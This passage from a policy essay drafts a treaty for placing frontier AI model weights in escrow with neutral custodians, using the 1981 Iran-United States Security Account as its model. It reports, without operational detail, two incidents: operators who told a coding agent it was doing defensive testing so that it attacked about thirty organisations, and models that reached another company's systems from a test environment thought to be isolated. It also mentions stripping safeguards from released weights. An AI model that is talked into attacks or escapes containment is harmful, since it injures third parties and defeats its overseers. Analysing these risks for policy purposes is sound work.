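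These times are longer than the four-month average, probably because open models improve in jumps. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it fell just short of GPT-5.4 Pro, which was then a little over four months old. But the older closed models it did match had been ahead of every open model for longer than that.

A leading model deposited on the day of its release would therefore be better than a free model for roughly four to eight months. If the depositor handed over the weights three months after release, that advantage would last only one to five months. If the depositor added a newly released leading model once a year, the escrow would still hold nothing better than a free model for a third to two thirds of the time.

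The estimate assumes that the recent lag continues and that the index measures what the dependent state needs. The second assumption is doubtful for cyber defence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test in which Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged about 20. The deposit might therefore stay useful for cyber defence longer than the index suggests.

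It also assumes that someone keeps publishing strong open models and that the dependent state can use them. Chinese companies now lead in open models. If China were the state giving up frontier AI, the deal would probably slow or end the releases that make a deposit obsolete. The escrow would then stay valuable longer, and the other dependent states would need it more because they would have lost their free alternative. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, which could have a similar effect.

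Even on the longer estimate, a default on weights would weaken the security much faster than Iran's default did. The money left in the Security Account could still pay awards years after Iran stopped replenishing it. If an AI-leading state stopped replacing its deposited weights, the custodian would still have the complete file, but within about eight months the model would probably be no better than one anyone could download for free.

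### Computing power and third parties

An American claimant could spend an award anywhere, but a state that receives model weights needs specialised chips, electricity and skilled staff to use them. Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on groups of 64 or more AI chips, and a government serving many users would need more. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of domestic facilities to run models for government and critical infrastructure at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI.

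An AI-leading state could therefore allow the weights to be released but make them useless by restricting chip sales. A credible deposit would have to include machines, or at least keep them somewhere the depositor could not switch them off. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, and that the host could seize them if the United States broke its commitment. Their proposal does not include weights, but adding them would give a dependent state something it could use immediately. The custodian would also not have to pay for an idle data centre.

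The strongest argument against handing over the file is the risk to third parties. When the depositary paid an award, nobody except Iran was worse off. A dangerous model could help its new holders, or anyone who stole it from them, attack people in countries that had no part in the agreement. Recipients can train out a model's safeguards once they have the weights. Largely the same capabilities make access to a model valuable for defence and its release dangerous, as the reported reason for the June 2026 order shows.

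These risks favour hosted access through the custodian. The weights would stay in its data centre, and if the arbitrators found that a state had been wrongfully cut off, the custodian would have to run the model for that state. It could limit the service to match the breach, refuse dangerous requests and stop if the arbitrators later changed their decision. This would restore much of the convenience of a money deposit.

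*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar measure, keeping model weights inside one or a few highly secure data centres so that a monitor knows where all use of the model takes place. It rates the feasibility as medium and estimates that the work would take one to five years. The security would have to hold against insiders from the country that hosts the data centre, which might require international staff. This would be much harder than the job of the Dutch depositary, which relied mainly on legal protections in 1981.

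Custodial hosting would still leave the dependent state relying on someone else's computers. The host country could come under pressure to stop the service, and the custodian might be able to see sensitive requests from the state's defence or intelligence agencies. An attack by the depositor would also be harder to deter. Patell and Guest suggest that a custodian could destroy a deposit as soon as it saw the depositor break its commitment, leaving nothing to seize. This works for money or chips that the depositor wants back. But a depositor of model weights would still have its own copy, so destroying the deposit would deprive the dependent state of the only copy it could use.

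## A weight escrow drafted from the account's terms

A weight escrow could reuse much of the Security Account's text. The seven clauses below are one possible draft of a treaty between an AI-leading state (the depositor) and states that have stopped developing frontier AI in return for access to its models (the dependent states).

### The custodians

> Clause 1. An escrow agent in one neutral country gives the instructions. A depositary in another neutral country stores the weights and runs the model. No court of a party may hear a claim against the agent or the depositary over this task, or seize the weights, keys or machines. With each deposit, the depositor grants all the export licences needed for storage, hosting and release, and may not revoke them.

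This keeps the division between Algeria's central bank and the Dutch depositary. The division was legal in 1981, but with weights it can also be technical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes encrypting weights so that only specified chips can decrypt and run them. It also describes splitting a model between data centres, so that one monitored site performs a small but essential part of the computation, such as a single layer. If the agent ran that part, a thief who copied everything at the depositary's site would have an incomplete model. A skilled thief might be able to repair a model missing one layer, so the agent should probably hold more than one.

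The draft also keeps the deposit outside the parties' territory, as the American notes of 1981 did with the money. The immunity should have fewer gaps than the account's did, because weights, unlike money, do not have to be moved to other banks to earn interest.

The sentence on licences is new. The American order of June 2026 covered any foreign person anywhere, and a similar order could forbid the custodian's staff to handle the weights. Dames & Moore lost its attachments partly because it held them under licences that the Treasury could revoke. A depositor could still try to revoke a licence it had promised to leave in place. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal noted in Case A1 that the escrow agent could not act outside its written instructions. The instructions for a weight escrow must therefore tell the agent in advance to disregard a revocation.

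### The first deposit

> Clause 2. Before the dependent states' commitments take effect, the depositor delivers the weights and everything else a competent operator needs to run them. The deposit counts only once the depositary has run the model and certified that its answers match those of the depositor's commercial service.

The draft follows the sequence of the hostage exchange, in which the money was in London before the hostages left Iran. It omits the 1981 formula, which funded the account from half of each incoming transfer, because a model does not arrive in instalments.

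The testing requirement has no equivalent in Paragraph 7 but is familiar in commercial software escrow, where a supplier leaves its source code with an escrow company, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Escrow companies sell several levels of testing. The simplest confirms that the files are readable and match a list. A fuller test builds a working program from the deposited code, and the most thorough also compares that program with the one the customer uses. Customers pay for testing because a deposit can look complete but lack a component or omit a step that only the supplier's engineers know.

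Weights don't have to be built the way source code does, but a deposit could still lack the software that serves the model to users or the files that convert text into numbers. The depositary should therefore run the most thorough test every time, using only the deposited material and its own staff. Commercial testing is designed mainly to catch careless suppliers, and a government that wanted to hide a fault in a model would be much harder to catch.

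### The duty to refresh

> Clause 3. The depositor delivers each new leading model under Clause 2 within 30 days after any customer, including the depositor's own government, gains access to it. If the deadline passes without an acceptable deposit, the depositary notifies all parties the same day.

The 30-day limit is the counterpart of the $500 million minimum. It depends on a release date, which is usually public and leaves little to dispute. Requiring a deposit that is "good enough" for the dependent states would be more natural but harder to apply. In Case A28, Iran proposed a similar test for the money, and the Tribunal could not have applied it without first deciding every remaining claim. Benchmark scores would not settle whether a deposit is good enough, because successive leading models often score within each other's margin of error.

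Leading models have recently stayed ahead of free ones for about four to eight months, so a model deposited on the last permitted day would still be better than free models for another three to seven months. The main loophole is that a government could use a new model secretly, and the depositary would not know that a deadline had begun.

The draft keeps the Technical Agreement's notice to all parties but replaces "promptly" with a number of days, so that a delay like Iran's after 1990 would become a breach on a known date. In *Case No. A28* (2000), the Tribunal remarked that the governments could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank over time. That would have suited a fund whose claims were running out, but not a weight escrow, because the dependent states would need the model as much in the tenth year as in the first.

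### Three responses to a missed refresh

| Response | What the depositor loses | What the dependent states have | If the notice was mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding of breach alone | Some reputation | An ageing model | The arbitrators correct the record |
| Automatic loss of a benefit | Income, for as long as the default lasts | An ageing model and the money they would have paid | The agent pays the depositor, with interest |
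| Release of the last deposit | Control of a model it has already replaced | A copy they can keep | Nobody can undo the release |

The Security Account relied on the first response, but Iran remained in default afterward. The same delay would do more harm in a weight escrow, because the deposited model would become outdated during the dispute.

Releasing the last deposit is a poorly timed response to a default, even if it seems the toughest one. On the first day, it would be far out of proportion to one late file. The threat then weakens every month as the model ages, so a depositor that got through the early months could ignore it. Release would also give more people access to a possibly dangerous model over what might have been an administrative delay.

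The automatic loss of a benefit fits the breach better. It grows with the length of the default and stops when the depositor complies.

> Clause 4. The dependent states pay for access to the depositor's models through the escrow agent. The agent forwards each month's payment if the deposit is current. If not, the agent holds the payment for 90 days and then returns it, unless the arbitrators find that the notice was mistaken. After twelve months of default, the dependent states' promise not to develop frontier AI lapses.

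The depositor has to accept this clause at the outset, as the United States' failed attempts to obtain something similar show. In Case A28, the United States asked to pay awards it owed Iran into the account, and compared this to a set-off. As authority, it cited the phrase "other enforcement of this Agreement" in the Technical Agreement and the Tribunal's earlier rulings on the interest and on Dollar Account No. 1. Iran replied that the phrase only waived the banks' immunity, and the Tribunal refused the request without settling the point. In *Case No. A33* (2004), the Tribunal held that it had no power to suspend Iran's claims either.

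The difficulty is getting a state's consent, not moving the money. In the 1996 settlement, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, Iran "requests and authorizes" the transfer of the balance of Dollar Account No. 2 to the Security Account. But a state in default has little reason to consent to measures against itself, so it must consent before it defaults.

The drafters of 1981 knew how to make a consequence follow automatically from a certificate. In the text of the General Declaration that the Dutch government published, five consecutive paragraphs impose duties on the United States "upon the making" of Algeria's certification that the hostages had left. The first requires it to revoke its trade sanctions. The only consequence the drafters attached to the depositary's notice of a shortfall was the duty to refill the account.

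A clause of this kind might not have changed Iran's behaviour. Iran's award in Case A27 was worth about $6 million in 1998, while the shortfall was about $246 million when it began. Withholding a benefit works only if the depositor is owed something large and regular. Clause 4 therefore uses the dependent states' payments for access, which would arrive every month and grow with their use of the models.

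These payments would also help secure compliance, as Account C did. Iran refilled the Security Account reliably while interest covered the cost, and much less reliably afterwards. A developer that received its customers' money only after its government had delivered the weights would have a reason to press for delivery.

### The release trigger

> Clause 5. The escrow agent sends regular test requests to the depositor's service from each dependent state. If the service fails in any of these states for 72 hours, the agent certifies a cut-off, and the depositary opens hosted access within seven days. A panel of three arbitrators decides within 30 days of the certificate whether to limit or suspend that access for safety reasons. The full tribunal then decides whether the cut-off was wrongful. Only the full tribunal may order the depositary to hand over the file, and only if hosted access has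 become impossible.

Only an award could trigger payment from the Security Account, and the escrow agent did not have to interpret it. In October 1992 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1992) recorded a settlement for the Sun Company. In three short operative paragraphs, it made the settlement binding, ordered payment of $130,450,000 from the account, and submitted the award to the President so that he could notify the escrow agent. This was probably one of the large payments that caused the shortfall of 5 November.

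Clause 5 keeps the agent's mechanical role but splits the trigger into two questions. The agent can certify whether a service answers requests, since this is almost as easy to observe as whether 52 people have left a country. Arbitrators then decide whether a government had a good reason to stop the service, and the dependent state has something to use while they consider it.

The Tribunal's own practice supports the use of provisional measures. Its decision in Case A33 lists sixteen interim awards from February 1983 to November 1985. In the first, issued about a year after the deadline for private claims, the Tribunal asked Iran to seek a halt to a lawsuit in an Iranian court. The Tribunal could therefore make limited rulings while larger questions were pending, even though it took seven years to decide Case A28. A ruling did not guarantee that a government would obey.

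Hosted access would also require the depositary to monitor for misuse, as the developer does now. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign, attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, whose operators told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent then attacked about thirty organisations before Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. The depositary would need similar monitoring from its first day of service, so the deposit should include the developer's misuse-detection tools as well as the model.

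### Costs, indemnity and closing

> Clause 6. The depositor pays half the cost of storage and testing, and the dependent states pay the other half. A dependent state pays for the computing power it uses during a cut-off, and the depositor reimburses it if the cut-off was wrongful. All parties are jointly and severally liable to indemnify the custodians. Between themselves, the two sides bear any loss equally unless the tribunal finds one of them at fault.

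The draft splits the depositary's fee equally, as in Case A1. It also splits the cost of testing the deposit equally, following the Technical Agreement's rule for the cost of valuing securities, the closest equivalent in 1981. The rule on computing power is new because the cost of running a model rises with use. The dependent state has to pay for computing power at first so that the service can begin before anyone has assigned blame, much as the Dutch depositary collected its fee while the governments argued over who owed it.

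The indemnity needs more detail than the Tribunal gave it. In Case A1, the Tribunal put off deciding how the two governments would divide a loss until one of the banks made a claim. That was reasonable when the custodians mainly held a known sum of money. A stolen model could cause damage far beyond the value of the deposit, and a small dependent state would not accept joint liability without knowing its share. Even with that detail, the indemnity would protect only the custodians. People in other countries attacked with a stolen model would have no claim under it, and it is hard to see who would insure them.

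> Clause 7. The escrow ends for a dependent state if that state breaks its promise not to develop frontier AI, or if all parties agree to end it. If the parties set a fixed term, time during a cut-off or missed refresh does not count towards it. A claim lapses if the claimant takes no step for two years. The depositary deletes each deposit after it has accepted two newer ones.

This replaces the Tribunal President's certification that Iran had satisfied every award. A weight escrow has no last claim to wait for, but it needs protection against claims that nobody pursues. One such claim, the American counterclaim over the F-14s, has kept the Security Account open for decades. The custodian has nothing to return at the end and can delete old files to reduce the risk of theft.

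The rule on fixed terms in Clause 7 comes from a dispute that the Tribunal discussed in Case A33. France had agreed to keep two of its agents on a Pacific island for three years, after their part in sinking the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand, but they returned to Paris early. In April 1990 arbitrators found that France had broken the agreement. They could not order France to send the agents back, because the obligation had expired the previous July. Without that rule, a depositor could cut off a dependent state in the last year of the treaty and wait for its own obligations to expire.

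### A cut-off on 1 March 2027

Suppose State A releases a leading model on 1 January 2027 and the depositary accepts it on 31 January. On 1 March, day 0, State A cuts off State B and says B's users have been bypassing the model's safeguards. B denies it. The outcome depends on the trigger.

Under the first version, a neutral official certifies on 4 March that the service has stopped, without considering A's safety reason, and the depositary gives B the file the next day. The second version requires a full ruling before B receives anything. If B files its case on day 0 and proceedings move at the speed of Case A28, the tribunal holds a hearing in April 2033 and rules on 21 May 2034. Under the third version, Clause 5, the depositary starts running the model for B by 11 March, and by 3 April the panel allows the service to continue without the functions A considers dangerous. The full tribunal's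 ruling again takes as long as in Case A28.

| Trigger | What B has on 1 July 2027 | On 1 March 2028 | On 1 March 2034 | What A loses if its safety reason was good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official's certificate, then release | The January model, if B can run it | A model probably no better than a free one | An obsolete file | Control of a two-month-old leading model, permanently |
| Full adjudication first | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; the ruling is eleven weeks away | Almost nothing |
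| Hosted access, then adjudication | Limited use of the January model | Limited use of A's current model, if A has kept refreshing | The same, or B's own programme if A has not | Control over B's use until the tribunal rules |

Releasing the weights on a certificate gives B the most in the first months, but if A was right, B's users then have the model without its safeguards and A cannot get it back. Full adjudication before release protects A from that mistake, but the remedy would be worthless to B because the model would be more than seven years old by 2034.

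Hosted access is the only version that helps B within days and lets the arbitrators correct an error. An error would still harm A, because B's users could carry out attacks or train another model on the answers before the arbitrators corrected it. The depositary could reduce both risks by limiting how much B used the service.

Whether B's access stays useful after the first few months depends on the refresh duty. Because one deposit serves every dependent state, A can cut off B and lose only B's payments, but if it stops refreshing the deposit, it loses the payments of all of them. A therefore has a reason to keep supplying the model that B is using. If A stops anyway, B may resume its own development after twelve months. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, which is a good reason not to make the period any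 longer.

Clause 5 works poorly if the case is slow. If the panel wrongly suspends B's access, B goes without it until 2034, so a decision three people made in 30 days would in effect settle the case. A deadline for the full tribunal would help, though it might be missed. In 1981 the governments took 210 days to conclude arrangements they had promised to conclude in 30.

### Objections to custody

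*Perhaps no suitable state will volunteer.* Algeria and the Netherlands risked little by holding money under immunity and an indemnity. A country that held leading model weights would attract foreign spies, and might anger a powerful government whenever it carried out a ruling. The best response is to offer the host guaranteed access to the model and the use of some of the chips. This would give the host an interest in the outcome, so the escrow agent, which certifies the cut-off, should be in a country that gets no such benefit.

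The parties could also divide the hosting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that licensed bodies in several participating states could run a shared model, partly because running it closer to users is faster. No single host would then have to do all the work, but thieves would have more sites to target.

If no neutral country agreed to be the host, the parties could put sealed machines in the dependent states. The weights would run only on those machines' chips, and only while the escrow agent authorised it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this kind of protection is unlikely to withstand physical attacks on the chips without substantial hardening, and a dependent state would have years to attempt them. There is therefore no adequate substitute for a neutral host with excellent security, and few countries are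 likely to be both sufficiently neutral and sufficiently secure.

*Someone may hack the custodian.* *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) notes that in some cases someone who steals the weights could use the full model for a tiny fraction of its training cost. Attackers' tools have also improved. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test in which the strongest closed models, running without their usual safeguards, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six or seven of every ten attempts. A custodian's data centre should be much better defended than that network.

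The deposited model could be a source of danger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, from a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment, and they regard containment as a discipline that any organisation can practise without owning a frontier model. That is encouraging for a neutral custodian, but less so because OpenAI failed despite having far more experience of running such models than a custodian would.

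The custodian's best defence is that developers already keep the same weights in data centres that face the same attackers, so an escrow adds one more target to those that exist. This is a good answer if the custodian is at least as secure as the developer, but a less secure custodian would give thieves an easier target.

*A government may coerce the custodian.* The 1981 immunities protected the banks in court, but a government can also threaten sanctions or withhold chips and spare parts. Separating the agent from the depositary protects against a forced release, because a government would have to coerce both. But it makes a forced stoppage easier, because hosted access stops if either gives in.

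The parties could reduce this problem with three key-holders in different countries, any two of whom could keep the model running. A government would then have to win over two of them to get the weights released or the model stopped. This would improve considerably on the two-custodian design, although all three key-holders would probably still depend on the same few chip suppliers. If the depositor controlled those suppliers, the key-holders could not protect the service for long, so the parties would need to stock spare machines in advance.

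*The depositor may prefer breach to release.* It could cut off every dependent state, stop refreshing the deposit and accept the loss of those states' payments. Iran made a similar choice on a smaller scale in 1992. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem" that makes this worse for AI. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that powerful AI has made much richer, and a state that expects to become that rich can promise restraint now and abandon it later. They add that the people in government and their aims will also change.

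Clause 4 partly addresses this. The payments at stake grow with use, the dependent states can resume their own development, and the last deposit gives them a working model for the first months. That may deter a government tempted by a passing dispute or by pressure from its own companies. It would not deter one so far ahead that it needed neither the dependent states' money nor their restraint, and no drafting can fix that. A dependent state would therefore be unwise to dismiss its researchers or sell its computing power when it signs.
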